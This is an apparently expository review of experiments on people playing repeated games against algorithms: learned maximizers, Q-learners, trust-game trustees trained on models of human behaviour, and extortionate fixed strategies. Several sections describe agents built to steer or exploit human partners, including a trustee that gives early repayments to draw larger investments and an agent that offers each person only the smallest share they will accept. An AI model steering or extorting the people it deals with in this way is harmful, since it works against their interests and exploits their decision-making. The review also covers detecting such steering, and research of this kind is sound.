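The first game helps to separate the effect of the description from that of experience, because participants knew only the description when they made their first move. More than half opened that game by cooperating, whichever kind of partner they had. With δ below the threshold, cooperation with the maximizer then fell sharply between the first game and the second. In a regression over all ten games and all three values of δ, opening cooperation fell by 1.8 percentage points a game against people, 2.4 against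 the imitator and 3.4 against the maximizer. Experience of being exploited therefore probably explains much of the difference between 28% and 9%, especially since those averages exclude the first three games.

The results at δ = 0.85 are harder to explain by the algorithms' behavior alone. Unlike the imitator, the maximizer always opened with cooperation, yet people opened with cooperation in 57% of games against the maximizer and 65% against the imitator. Blonski and colleagues argue that people's reluctance to cooperate with an algorithm outweighed the effect of its cooperative play. This would explain why people cooperated less with the maximizer than with other people, but not why they cooperated less with it than with the imitator, which was also an algorithm. The announced profit motive might have put people off, or they may have discovered that the maximizer tolerated some defection.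 The evidence for a difference between the two algorithms is also weak. Blonski and colleagues describe it as statistically significant only for values of δ below the threshold, and over all rounds at 0.85 people cooperated slightly more with the maximizer (54%) than with the imitator (50%).

People who defect against a partner that would have cooperated may be making a mistake rather than showing an attitude toward machines. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026), people played against a program that they knew was following grim trigger. Only 1% to 3% of them played exactly as a payoff-maximizing player would in all their games, and only 3% to 8% did so at least 95% of the time. People would surely also make mistakes against an algorithm if they were told only its goal.

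A direct test of the effect of stating the objective would have two groups play against the same maximizer and tell only one group what it maximizes. Blonski and colleagues did ask participants after the last game which goal best described their opponents' play: maximizing the opponent's own payoff, maximizing cooperation, equalizing payoffs, maximizing the total payoff, or minimizing the participant's payoff. The 2024 paper does not report the answers. The University of Würzburg's *Research* page lists a revised version, *Cooperation and Predictability in Human-Algorithm Interaction*, as under revision for the *RAND Journal of Economics*.

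### Q-learners trained against each other

The maximizer learned from a partner that was already willing to cooperate. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studied algorithms that had to establish cooperation from scratch, with a partner that was still learning. These algorithms used Q-learning, a close relative of Expected SARSA, the maximizer's method. The main difference is that Q-learning updates its estimates using the value of the best move in the next state, while Expected SARSA averages over the moves the algorithm might make. In the main version, each algorithm remembered only the previous round, so it had four states and eight estimates to learn.

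Two such algorithms played each other until neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or until they had played a billion. During training, each sometimes chose a move at random, but less often as training went on. Kasberger and colleagues then measured cooperation over a further 1,000 rounds. They did this for 1,000 pairs in each game. A player received 50 for defecting against a cooperator, 12 for cooperating with a defector, and 25 when both defected. The reward for mutual cooperation, R, was 32, 40 or 48.

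For comparison, the researchers used laboratory data on people playing other people. Most of the data came from earlier studies, but they ran new sessions with 240 participants for the four games that lacked data. No person played against an algorithm. The table gives the share of cooperative moves, first for people and then for Q-learners.

| δ | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% / 0% | 21% / 0% | 45% / 3% |
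| 0.75 | 19% / 0% | 60% / 0.4% | 68% / 31% |
| 0.9 | 36% / 9% | 80% / 39% | 89% / 66% |
| 0.95 | 52% / 38% | 83% / 55% | 88% / 60% |

People cooperated more in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight.

Applying the formula for δ* to these payoffs gives thresholds of 0.82, 0.61 and 0.39 for the three values of R. With R at 40 and δ at 0.75, well above the threshold, people cooperated in 60% of moves and Q-learners almost never did. Blonski and colleagues' maximizer also pursued its own discounted payoff, yet it opened with cooperation in every game it played above the threshold. The training partner most likely explains the difference. A learner facing the imitator could discover that its cooperation was often returned. Two untrained learners have no such partner at first, and the same difficulty led Foerster and colleagues' naive learners to mutual defection.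 The payoffs and the number of states also differed between the two studies, so the comparison does not isolate the partner's effect.

More random experimentation during training did not reliably make Q-learners more cooperative. When Kasberger and colleagues increased it fiftyfold, Q-learners overtook people's cooperation rate by 2 to 4 percentage points in the two games where δ was 0.95 and R was 40 or 48. In many of the less favorable games, they cooperated even less than before. With R at 40 and δ at 0.9, for example, their cooperation rate fell from about 39% to about 20%.

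The algorithms that cooperated also used different strategies from people. In the games most favorable to cooperation, people mainly used grim trigger and tit-for-tat. Q-learners mainly used win-stay lose-shift and a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift lose-shift, which cooperates only after a round in which both players defected. Two algorithms that follow it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time.

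This odd strategy can arise by accident. Two learners that defect in every state keep receiving 25, and their estimates of the value of defecting after mutual defection may sink below their estimates for cooperating. If both start cooperating at about the same time, each receives R and raises its estimate for cooperating in that state. Once they stop experimenting, the strategy can become permanent. A partner can easily exploit it by always defecting, which earns 50 and 25 in alternate rounds, an average of 37.5. Two algorithms that follow the strategy average 36.5 even when R is 48.

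Such algorithms usually train with a single partner, but people in laboratory experiments change partners after each repeated game. When Kasberger and colleagues trained Q-learners in groups of ten and reshuffled the pairs in the same way, win-shift lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. Cooperation stayed below 10% except when δ was 0.95 and R was 40 or 48, so training the algorithms in more human-like conditions widened the gap between them and people.

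## A trustee trained for maximum gain or for equal earnings

Blonski and colleagues trained their maximizer against a program that replayed human choices. A few years earlier, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) had used a similar approach in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* to train two agents. One was trained to maximize its own total earnings, and the other to make its total equal to its human partner's. Both learned the same game by the same method from the same model of human behavior, so any difference in how they played most likely came from their objectives.

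### The ten-round trust game

In each of the game's ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and sends any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much of the tripled sum to return. In this experiment, people were the investors, and the trustee was an AI that could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

Suppose the investor sends 10 units. The trustee receives 30 and returns a third of them. The investor now has the 10 units held back plus the 10 returned, and the trustee has the other 20, so each ends the round with 20. In general, if the investor sends x units and the trustee returns a fraction f, the investor earns 20 − x + 3xf and the trustee earns 3x(1 − f). Together they earn 20 + 2x, which is highest when the investor sends everything. Investing pays the investor only if f is above 1/3. The two earn the same amount when f = 2/3 − 10/(3x):

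| Units sent | After tripling | Share returned for equal earnings | Each player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0% | 15 |
| 10 | 30 | 33% | 20 |
| 15 | 45 | 44% | 25 |
| 20 | 60 | 50% | 30 |

If the investor sends fewer than 5 units, the trustee finishes the round behind even if it keeps everything.

A trustee that maximizes only its own total has no reason to return anything in the last round. An investor who foresees this sends nothing in round ten, and by backward induction sends nothing in any earlier round, so the investor ends with 200 units and the trustee with none. But *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that human investors in trust games send about half of their endowment on average, and human trustees return about 37% of the proceeds, slightly more than the third at which investors break even.

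### Building a model of people and training against it

Each trustee needed hundreds of thousands of training steps, too many to run with people, so Dezfouli and colleagues trained the agents on a simulated investor. To build it, they recruited 232 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had them invest with a trustee that chose its repayments at random. People generally invested more after the trustee returned a larger share.

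The researchers then trained a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one round to the next, to predict these people's investments. The network updated its state from what the person had invested and received, then gave a probability for each of five ranges of investment, from 0–4 units up to 17–20. Training raised the probabilities it assigned to the investments people actually made. According to the supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues, the network that predicted best had only three recurrent units, so it summarized a person's whole history of play in three numbers.

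With this network frozen, two trustees trained against it by deep Q-learning, a form of Q-learning that replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. Each trustee's inputs were the simulated investor's internal state and predicted probabilities, the current investment, and the round number. Only the reward differed:

- MAX received, after each round, the amount it had kept.
- FAIR received nothing until the tenth round, and then a penalty equal to the gap between the two players' totals.

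Because FAIR's reward depends only on the final totals, it can offset an unequal split in one round with another round. If a person sends 10 units every time, FAIR cannot return exactly a third, which would equalize earnings in each round, but it can return 25% in two rounds and 50% in another. The person then earns 17.5 + 17.5 + 25 = 60, and FAIR earns 22.5 + 22.5 + 15 = 60. The reward also doesn't measure how much the players earn. A game that ends with 150 units each, because the person sent 5 units every round and got nothing back, earns the same reward as one that ends with 300 each.

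When new participants played, they made the investments instead of the predictive network. The network used their moves to update its internal state, and the trustee used that state to choose the next repayment. The trustee could therefore adjust to each person's play within the ten rounds, although neither network received further training.

### Generous openings under both objectives

The researchers tested MAX on 209 new people and FAIR on 155, paying each person a fixed 40 cents plus one cent per unit earned. MAX made high repayments at first, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When someone invested only about 4 units early in the game, MAX returned as much as 75%, or 9 of the 12 units it had received, to encourage larger investments later.

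FAIR also made large repayments on small early investments. These repayments widen the earnings gap at first but can reduce it over the whole game by encouraging larger investments. If a person sends 4 units and the trustee returns 9 of the 12, the person ends the round with 25 and the trustee with 3. If the trustee kept all 12, they would end much closer, at 16 and 12. But a person who gets nothing back may stop investing, and every round without an investment puts the trustee another 20 units behind. If early generosity leads the person to send all 20 units in a later round, the trustee can return 25% and earn 45 to the person's 15, a lead of 30 that more than offsets the earlier gap of 22. Later in the game, FAIR's repayments followed the size of the investment, and it returned around 30% after an investment of 10 units.

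A person who got 75% back in an early round could not have told from that repayment which trustee sent it. A refusal to repay in the last round would not identify the trustee either, because the FAIR objective can also lead to one. For example, if the trustee is 60 units behind and the person sends 20, keeping everything makes the totals equal.

Over the whole game, MAX earned significantly more than FAIR or the random trustee, and FAIR produced a smaller gap between the players' earnings than either of the others. MAX and FAIR both did slightly worse with people than with the simulated investor. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which later reused the method, put MAX's earnings from people at 273 units. A trustee would earn 300 if the investor sent everything in every round and got half back, but MAX could not make people invest that much.

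The random trustee is a weaker baseline than it looks. Its repayments average 50%, so it keeps about 1.5 units for every unit invested. A trustee that always returned 25% would keep 2.25, and would earn more than the random one unless investments fell by over a third. Dezfouli and colleagues did not test such a fixed rule, so their results show that a trustee trained to maximize its own earnings earned more than the random one, but not how much it gained by learning when to be generous.

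### How far the result depends on the model of people

The simulated investor was trained only on data from people who faced random repayments. A trained trustee repays in a pattern, and may lead people into situations that the model has little data on. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge this problem and kept the network small partly because of it. They suggest collecting new data from people who play the trained agent, retraining the model on that data, and repeating the process.

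Another of their experiments shows how closely such an agent is fitted to the model it is trained against. People chose repeatedly between two options, and an agent decided in advance which choices would earn a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each option but could time them to steer people toward one. The 157 participants chose that option 70% of the time, compared with 50% for an even split. In simulations, the agent trained on human data steered the human model in 76% of choices but a Q-learning program in only 55%. An agent trained against Q-learners steered them in 73% of choices but the human model in only 58%.

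The trust game's fixed length also matters. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics* cites a finding that experienced players trust much less when they know how many rounds remain than when the game may continue. Participants played MAX for ten rounds and had no later game in which to use what they had learned from its final refusal. The experiment also did not vary what participants knew about the trustee's goal. CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, describes them as playing against a computer. If they had been told that the computer was maximizing its own earnings, they might have interpreted its early repayments differently.

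### The same method with a group's welfare as the objective

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) applied the two-step method to a longer game and reversed the roles. The agent, a "social planner", shared out units from a common pool among four people. Each person decided how much to give back and kept the rest. The returned units grew by 40% and refilled the pool, up to a limit of 200 units, and the game ended early if the pool was emptied. The planner's objective was to maximize the total the four people kept over the whole game. It trained on neural networks that imitated human players, and the people who later played with it did not know the game would last 40 rounds.

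Koster and colleagues compared the planner with three fixed rules, using 40 groups for each. When a rule gave everyone an equal share, only 5% of groups reached the last round with all four people still receiving units. When it gave shares in proportion to what each person had last returned, no group did, because anyone who once returned nothing received nothing from then on. With a mixture of the two rules, 30% did. With the trained planner, 65% of groups reached the last round with at least one person still receiving units, and all four were still receiving them in 55% of those groups, or about 36% of all groups. People also earned more in total with the planner than under any of the fixed rules. The planner typically cut off a person who had returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer to bring them back. An agent that maximizes a joint total may therefore punish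 defectors, as the theory suggested, when punishment leads people to cooperate again.

Koster and colleagues also retrained their model of people, adding data from 453 groups, some of which had played with the planner. They trained a second planner on the new model and had groups play three games in a row. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. People's total earnings rose from the first game to the third with the second planner, and fell under the proportional rule. The planner's success did not depend on inexperienced players or a fixed ending. MAX might not succeed under the same conditions, because it profited at its partners' expense and they could learn to stop investing. Blonski and colleagues' participants similarly learned not to open with cooperation against the maximizer when δ was low.

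The researchers wrote a simple rule that shared the pool almost in proportion to past returns until the pool was nearly full, and more equally after that. People earned more with the second planner, but they judged the rule fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play with it again.

### Language models in the investor's place

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 play the human role. They told each model that it was an investor in a ten-round trust game and should maximize its earnings. Each model first played 200 games with a random trustee. The researchers used this data to train a predictive network for that model, and then a MAX and a FAIR trustee to play against the model. Each pairing played 50 test games.

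MAX earned 377 units from GPT-3.5, over 100 more than from people, because GPT-3.5 kept investing heavily after low repayments. Against Gemini-1.5, MAX earned 205 units and Gemini-1.5 earned 224, which implies that Gemini-1.5 sent an average of about 11 units a round. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 sent so little that MAX earned less than they did, even though it occasionally made high repayments to keep them investing.

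An investor who never sends anything finishes ahead of MAX by 200 units to 0, so finishing ahead is not in itself a sign of good judgment. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost as cautious with FAIR as with MAX, and both they and the FAIR trustee earned little. People and their FAIR trustee both earned a lot, with only a small gap between them. Newer versions have replaced all four language models, so these results may not describe current ones.

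The FAIR trustee trained for GPT-3.5 returned little or nothing in the early rounds, since GPT-3.5 kept investing anyway, and repaid more later to even out the totals. An observer who saw only the early rounds would have taken it for a selfish agent. The trustees trained for people opened generously under both the FAIR and the selfish objective.

### Detecting that an agent is steering someone

In 2026, George, Iyer and colleagues proposed a way to detect such steering from records of a person's choices (*Attractor Inversion*). They studied two tasks that Dezfouli and colleagues had used. In one, people choose between two options. In the other, people press a key when they see one symbol and hold back when they see another, while an agent orders the symbols to cause mistakes.

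George and colleagues fitted four-unit recurrent networks to people's choices and calculated each network's fixed points, meaning the preference it would settle on if the same event kept recurring. For one option chosen repeatedly without reward, the fixed point was −0.24 in ordinary play and +1.11 when an agent was steering the person. These values are log-odds, where zero means indifference, so the preference had changed direction. The fixed points for rewarded choices did not shift significantly. George and colleagues propose fitting such a network to each user's record and flagging anyone whose fixed point drifts outside the normal range. People's fixed points before any steering predicted how susceptible they would be to it, with a correlation of −0.60. Of the people steered, 36% resisted.

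Neither task involves trust between two players, so the proposal has not been tested on agents like MAX and FAIR. Even if it worked there, it would probably flag both, because each trustee tries to change how much people invest. To tell them apart, an auditor would also need the trustee's later repayments and both players' running totals.

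## Extortionate and generous programs against human players

Dezfouli and colleagues' trustees needed a model of human behavior and hundreds of thousands of training steps, but a program can control how its earnings relate to its partner's with much less. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that it needs only four fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. With suitable probabilities, the two players' average payoffs in a long prisoner's dilemma always lie on a straight line that the program's designer has chosen. The partner can only move both scores along that line. Press and Dyson called these rules zero-determinant strategies because their proof sets a determinant to zero.

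### How four probabilities fix the line

One example is the program that later experiments used most. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it defects in the first round. It then cooperates with probability 9/13 (0.692) after mutual cooperation and 7/13 (0.538) after a round in which only its partner cooperated. It always defects after its partner defects.

For each of the four possible outcomes, the table shows how the program's chance of cooperating changes from this round to the next and compares the players' gains, measured from the 1 point that each gets for mutual defection. After mutual cooperation, for instance, the program's chance of cooperating falls from 1 to 9/13.

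| Program, partner | Change in program's chance of cooperating | Program's gain minus three times partner's gain |
|---|---|---|
| C, C | −4/13 | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 |
| C, D | −1 | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 |
| D, C | +7/13 | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 − 3 × 0 = 0 |

Each number in the last column is 13 times the number beside it. Over a long game the changes in the middle column must average zero, because the program can switch from cooperation to defection only about as often as it switches back. The last column must then average zero too, so the program's average gain is three times its partner's, however the partner plays. Press and Dyson also proved that a partner gets no advantage from remembering more of the game or from changing strategy quickly.

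If the partner always cooperates, only the first and third rows of the table can occur. The share of rounds in which the program cooperates, x, then satisfies x = 0.692x + 0.538(1 − x), so x = 7/11, or about 64%. The partner earns 3 points when the program cooperates and nothing when it defects, an average of 1.91 per round. The program earns 3 points when it cooperates and 5 when it defects, an average of 3.73. If the partner always defects, both earn an average of 1 point per round. A partner who wants only points should therefore always cooperate, although the program gains three times as much from this as the partner does.

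That multiple of three is called the extortion factor, which the designer can choose. Strategies with a factor of 1, such as tit-for-tat, treat the players equally. With a factor of 5, if the partner always cooperates, the program earns 3.94 points and the partner earns 1.59. As the factor grows further, their scores approach 4.33 and 1, and the partner has less and less reason to cooperate.

Changing the four probabilities changes the line that relates the two players' scores. A program that cooperates with probabilities 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 after the outcomes in the table holds its partner to an average of exactly 2 points, whatever the partner does. Generous strategies fix the ratio between the players' shortfalls below the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 points, whereas extortionate strategies fix the ratio between their gains above the mutual-defection payoff. One generous program used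 in experiments cooperates in the first round and whenever its partner cooperated in the previous round. It also cooperates 18% of the time after only its partner defected and 36% of the time after both defected. Its average shortfall is always three times its partner's. Both players average 3 points if the partner always cooperates. If the partner always defects, the partner averages 2.23 points and the program 0.69.

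In an online discussion, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), Press recalled finding the first of these strategies by accident. A search program he had written kept crashing because it relied on each player's strategy affecting that player's own score. In the same discussion, the game theorists Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak pointed out that two extortioners who meet gain nothing from each other, so a population that adopts extortion does badly. Dyson noted that in a computer tournament run by other researchers, an extortionate strategy won many matches but scored few points, while a generous one did the opposite.

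How an extortioner would fare against people depends on how they think about it. Press and Dyson distinguished two kinds of partner. One simply adjusts its play to raise its own score, and will end up cooperating without the extortioner having to adjust in turn. The other believes that the extortioner might change its strategy if it meets resistance, so the game resembles an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Refusing an unfair share forfeits it, but may bring a better offer.

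### Extortioners that finished ahead and earned less

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) ran the first test with people in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, and McAvoy and colleagues later reanalyzed the experiment. Sixty biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four programs, for payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents. Two of the programs were the strong extortioner and the strong generous program described above. The other two were mild versions that used a factor of 1.5 instead of 3. The instructions did not say how long the game would last or whether the partner was a person or a computer.

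The next table gives each program's average earnings in cents per round, alongside what it would earn in a long game with a student who always cooperated.

| Program | Students | With full cooperation | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 37.3 | 19.2 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | 33.1 | 20.8 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 30.0 | 23.5 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 30.0 | 23.7 |

The extortioners earned more than their student partners and the generous programs earned less than theirs, as the theory requires. But the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortioners. Students cooperated in 67.7% of rounds with a generous program and in only 34.2% with an extortioner. Students earned about 28 cents a round with the strong generous program and about 13 cents with the strong extortioner.

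The gap in cooperation widened during the game. With the generous programs, cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With the extortionate programs, it rose from 30% to 40%, a change small enough to be due to chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the players facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 students facing a generous program.

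Money does not explain the difference, since students had slightly more to gain from cooperating with the extortioner. A student who moved from no cooperation to full cooperation could earn 9.1 cents more a round against the strong extortioner and 7.7 cents more against the strong generous program. Students might have needed more time to discover this incentive, since both programs acted partly at random. Hilbe and colleagues reply that the generous programs were just as complex, yet students learned to cooperate with them.

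Ordinary reciprocity could produce much of the pattern. Students cooperated 81% of the time after their partner had cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise. A person playing strict tit-for-tat would cooperate with the strong generous program in every round. With the strong extortioner, the same person would soon get stuck in mutual defection, because neither player cooperates after a round in which both defected. Both outcomes could occur even if the person didn't notice or mind that the earnings were unequal.

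Aversion to inequality leads to a similar prediction. If a student's average gain over mutual defection is g, the strong extortioner's is 3g, which puts the student 2g behind. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, where α measures how much a person dislikes being behind, cooperating more makes the student worse off whenever α is above 1/2. With the mild extortioner, the student is only g/2 behind, and α would have to be above 2. McAvoy and colleagues reanalyzed the data and did find a smaller difference in cooperation between the two mild programs than between the two strong ones. But the mild extortioner also returns cooperation more often than the strong one, so reciprocity would have the same effect. More than half of the students said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

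Hilbe and colleagues describe the refusal to cooperate as costly punishment. A student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often with the strong extortioner lost 1.1 cents a round, while the program lost 2.9 cents. The program lost about 2.6 cents for each cent the student gave up, close to the ratio in experiments where people can pay to fine one another. This calculation is possible only because the program's rule is known and fixed. When two people play each other, an observer usually cannot tell whether defection is a sacrifice or the best reply to a partner who would have defected anyway.

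The figures show that refusing to cooperate lowered both the students' payoffs and the extortioner's, but not that students intended it as punishment. In a later review, *Extortion*, Milinski (2021) says that students gave in to the extortioners during the first half of the game and then punished them. The averages do not fit this account well, since cooperation started low and rose slightly. If students hoped to change the program's strategy, they could not have succeeded, because its probabilities of cooperating were fixed.

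### Longer games against a known computer

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that the earlier experiment's 60 rounds were too few, and that its students had reacted to what they took for a human opponent. They paired 256 students with either the strong extortioner or the strong generous program from that experiment. The students were split evenly by program, by number of rounds (60 or 500), and by whether they knew their partner was a computer, which made eight groups of 32.

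Against students who did not know, the generous program earned more than the extortioner in 60 rounds, as before, and its advantage was larger in 500. Against those who knew, the two programs earned about the same in 60 rounds. Extortion earned more only with both disclosure and 500 rounds, at 2.94 points a round against 2.26 for generosity. Half of the extortioners in that condition averaged more than 3 points, which no generous program can do. In the last 60 rounds their average reached 3.13.

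Students in these long, disclosed games cooperated with both programs at similar rates, 68% with the extortioner and 65% with the generous program. Between the first 100 rounds and the last 100, cooperation rose from 56% to 76% with the extortioner and from 51% to 72% with the generous program. In the other three conditions, cooperation rose over time with the generous program but not with the extortioner.

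Students needed both the extra rounds and the knowledge that they faced a computer. The strong extortioner responds to a lone act of cooperation with defection 46% of the time, so a student has to cooperate many times to discover that cooperating earns more. Sixty rounds give little opportunity for this. But extra rounds don't help a student who answers each defection with another, because that student never cooperates enough to find out. Wang and colleagues found that students who knew they faced a computer were more willing to cooperate after it had defected, and suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine.

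Another possible reason follows from Press and Dyson's distinction between partners. People who know that their opponent is a computer may conclude that it cannot be taught and that refusing is therefore pointless. Wang and colleagues left open whether people would respond the same way to a human who used a fixed strategy, and whether knowing that the strategy was fixed would speed up learning. Their experiment cannot separate a change in feelings about fairness from a change in beliefs about what refusal could achieve. Disclosure also does not always encourage cooperation. Participants in Blonski and colleagues' experiment cooperated less with partners they knew to be algorithms.

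The results also qualify the claim by McAvoy and colleagues that people who know they face a computer cooperate equally with extortionate and generous programs. In Wang and colleagues' data, this was true only over 500 rounds. In 60 rounds, students who knew they faced a computer still cooperated significantly more with the generous program, so slow learning must be part of the explanation.

These programs had no objective. Researchers set their probabilities in advance, and the programs did not learn from their partners. The experiments can show how people respond to a rule, and therefore which rule would suit a designer with a given objective. A designer who wanted the program to finish ahead of its partner would choose extortion in every condition. One who wanted the most points for the program would choose generosity in short games with an unidentified partner and extortion in long games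 with an identified computer. One who wanted the largest joint total would choose generosity even in those long games. The linear relations that the programs enforce between the two players' scores imply that the students averaged about 1.65 points with the extortioner and 2.75 with the generous program, for joint totals of roughly 4.6 and 5.0.

### Paying people to finish ahead

To see what an objective does, an experimenter has to change it and let the player choose a strategy. Becks and Milinski (2019) did this with human pairs in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*. They had 102 students play 49 rounds in fixed pairs, without telling them the number of rounds, and used the same payoffs per round as Hilbe and colleagues. In 15 pairs, there was no reward for finishing ahead. In 18 pairs, one randomly chosen student could win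 an extra €10 by earning at least 10% more than the partner, and both students knew who had been chosen. In the other 18 pairs, either student could win the €10. In all three conditions, each student could also receive €5 if the pair earned more than 30 cents a round. This payment was meant to keep pairs from getting stuck in mutual defection.

| | No €10 bonus | €10 bonus for one | €10 bonus for either |
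|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds of mutual defection | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Cents per player per round, from the game itself | 23.1 | 18.9 | 19.0 |

The €10 bonus was large compared with the €14.70 that each student would have earned from the game itself by cooperating in all 49 rounds. The extra conflict reduced average earnings from the game by only about €2. Of the 18 students who could win the bonus but whose partners could not, ten won it. A student who cared only about money therefore had good reason to try for it. The bonus also affected these partners, who defected in 62% of rounds, compared with 69% for the students who could win it.

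Becks and Milinski then looked for players who behaved like extortioners or like the generous programs. They found generous-looking players in the pairs without the €10 bonus and extortionate-looking ones in the pairs with it. The extortionate-looking players earned less from the game itself than the generous ones because their partners often refused to cooperate, but the €10 more than made up for this. Their partners' defections did not make them more cooperative. They returned cooperation less often in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30 when only one player could win the bonus, and about as often when either player could.

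This second finding is weaker than it looks, because only players who finished at least 10% ahead counted as extortioners. Players who exploited their partners at first and then gave way would often have missed that mark, so Becks and Milinski would have left them out when measuring how long extortioners persisted. They also acknowledge that the behavior was not extortion in Press and Dyson's strict sense. The comparison in the table includes all the students, so it avoids this selection problem. It is direct evidence that rewarding players for finishing ahead reduces cooperation, even when their partners can retaliate.

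The students' feelings about each other showed the same pattern. Asked whether they would play with the same partner again, on a scale from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all), partners rated generous players 2.0 on average. They rated extortioners 5.1 when only the extortioner could win the bonus, while those extortioners rated their partners 2.8. When both players could win it, both sides gave ratings close to neutral.

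Becks and Milinski concluded that extortion persists when being more competitive brings an extra reward. It can also persist when partners have no effective way to resist. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), a central player played separate games with two partners while a third person waited without pay. Every ten rounds, the central player could replace one partner with the person waiting. Of the 29 central players with this power, 13 behaved as extortioners. These extortioners averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while the other 16 central players averaged 22.1. When the central player could not replace anyone, only one behaved as an extortioner.

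Extortion can also succeed without a bonus or the power to replace partners. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, used a different game, in which the first player does best by cooperating if the second is likely enough to cooperate. The first player saw either the second player's last move or the share of all earlier rounds in which that person had cooperated. When first players saw the overall share, 34% of second players earned more than the mutual-cooperation payoff, and this rose to 59% when second players committed to a cooperation rate in advance. When first players saw only the last move, no second player earned more than that payoff, with or without a commitment. A player who cooperates three times out of four can build up an acceptable record, but someone who sees only the last move cannot tell occasional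 defection from constant defection.

Milinski's review estimates that about 40% of the players in these experiments were potential extortioners, and suggests that the same may be true of people in general. But the share was close to zero in games where the players were equal and got no bonus for finishing ahead, so the 40% probably reflects the rewards and powers the players had more than how many people are extortionate by nature.

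### An agent that offers the least a person will accept

Press and Dyson advised that an extortioner facing a partner who might resist should watch for refusals and lower the extortion factor if necessary. The programs in the experiments could not do that. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) models an agent that does something similar by estimating the smallest share each person will accept and offering exactly that.

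The main model uses the ultimatum game. Each simulated person offers a share p and accepts any share of at least q. People copy others who earn more, and occasionally try something new. When they know nothing about one another's past choices, both p and q fall toward zero, since a low offer saves money and refusing one earns nothing. Artificial agents change this by rewarding people for demanding and offering more. If an agent offers each person exactly q, someone who insists on 40% gets 40%, while someone who would accept 10% gets only 10%, so demanding more earns more. The agents also accept high offers more often than low ones, which rewards people for offering more.

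In simulations where agents accounted for a tenth of a person's interactions, the population could settle in any of three states, depending on where it started. In one, people became fairer to everybody. In another, the agents had no lasting effect and offers stayed near zero. In the third, people's demands rose above what they offered, so they rejected one another's offers but still reached agreements with the agents. Cimpeanu and Stewart could eliminate this third state by raising the offer that agents accept half the time from a quarter to an equal split.

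They then extended the idea to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means paying a cost to give the partner a larger benefit. A person keeps playing only while receiving at least a share q of the pair's total. The agent looks for a strategy based on the previous round that guarantees the person this share but never more than half. An extortionate strategy does this if its extortion factor is low enough. A factor of 1.5 leaves the partner 40% of the joint gain, and a factor of 3 leaves 25%, so a person who insists on 40% would tolerate the mild extortioner in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment but not the strong one.

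Suitable strategies can be rare. When the benefit of cooperation was 1.5 times its cost and the person insisted on 40%, only about one in 10,000 randomly chosen strategies qualified. Disclosing that the agent was artificial generally made them rarer, except when disclosure led people to accept less or to cooperate more profitably. Wang and colleagues' long games may be such an exception, since students who knew they were playing a computer came to accept a very unequal division. The model uses no data from people, and it assumes that in the repeated game the agent knows each person's minimum exactly. A real agent would have to learn that minimum from refusals, each of which lowers both players' payoffs.

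### Computer opponents with social preferences

Unlike the fixed programs, the computer opponents in Pulcu's (2024) *Individualistic attitudes in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma undermine evolutionary fitness* had preferences about payoffs. Pulcu reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which 50 people made ultimatum offers to two computer responders, 120 to each. In every trial, a participant chose one of two divisions, and the responder accepted or rejected it. The chance of acceptance depended on a weighted sum of the responder's payoff, the participant's payoff and the gap between them. The weight on the participant's payoff was positive for the responder that Pulcu calls prosocial and negative for the individualistic one. Both weighted inequality negatively, the prosocial one more strongly. Participants were not told these weights, but they first watched each responder's decisions and practiced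 predicting them.

Pulcu treated the results as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. A participant cooperated by choosing the offer that seemed more likely to be accepted, and the responder by accepting it. Participants cooperated more with the prosocial responder and earned more from it. The individualistic responder earned more than its human partners.

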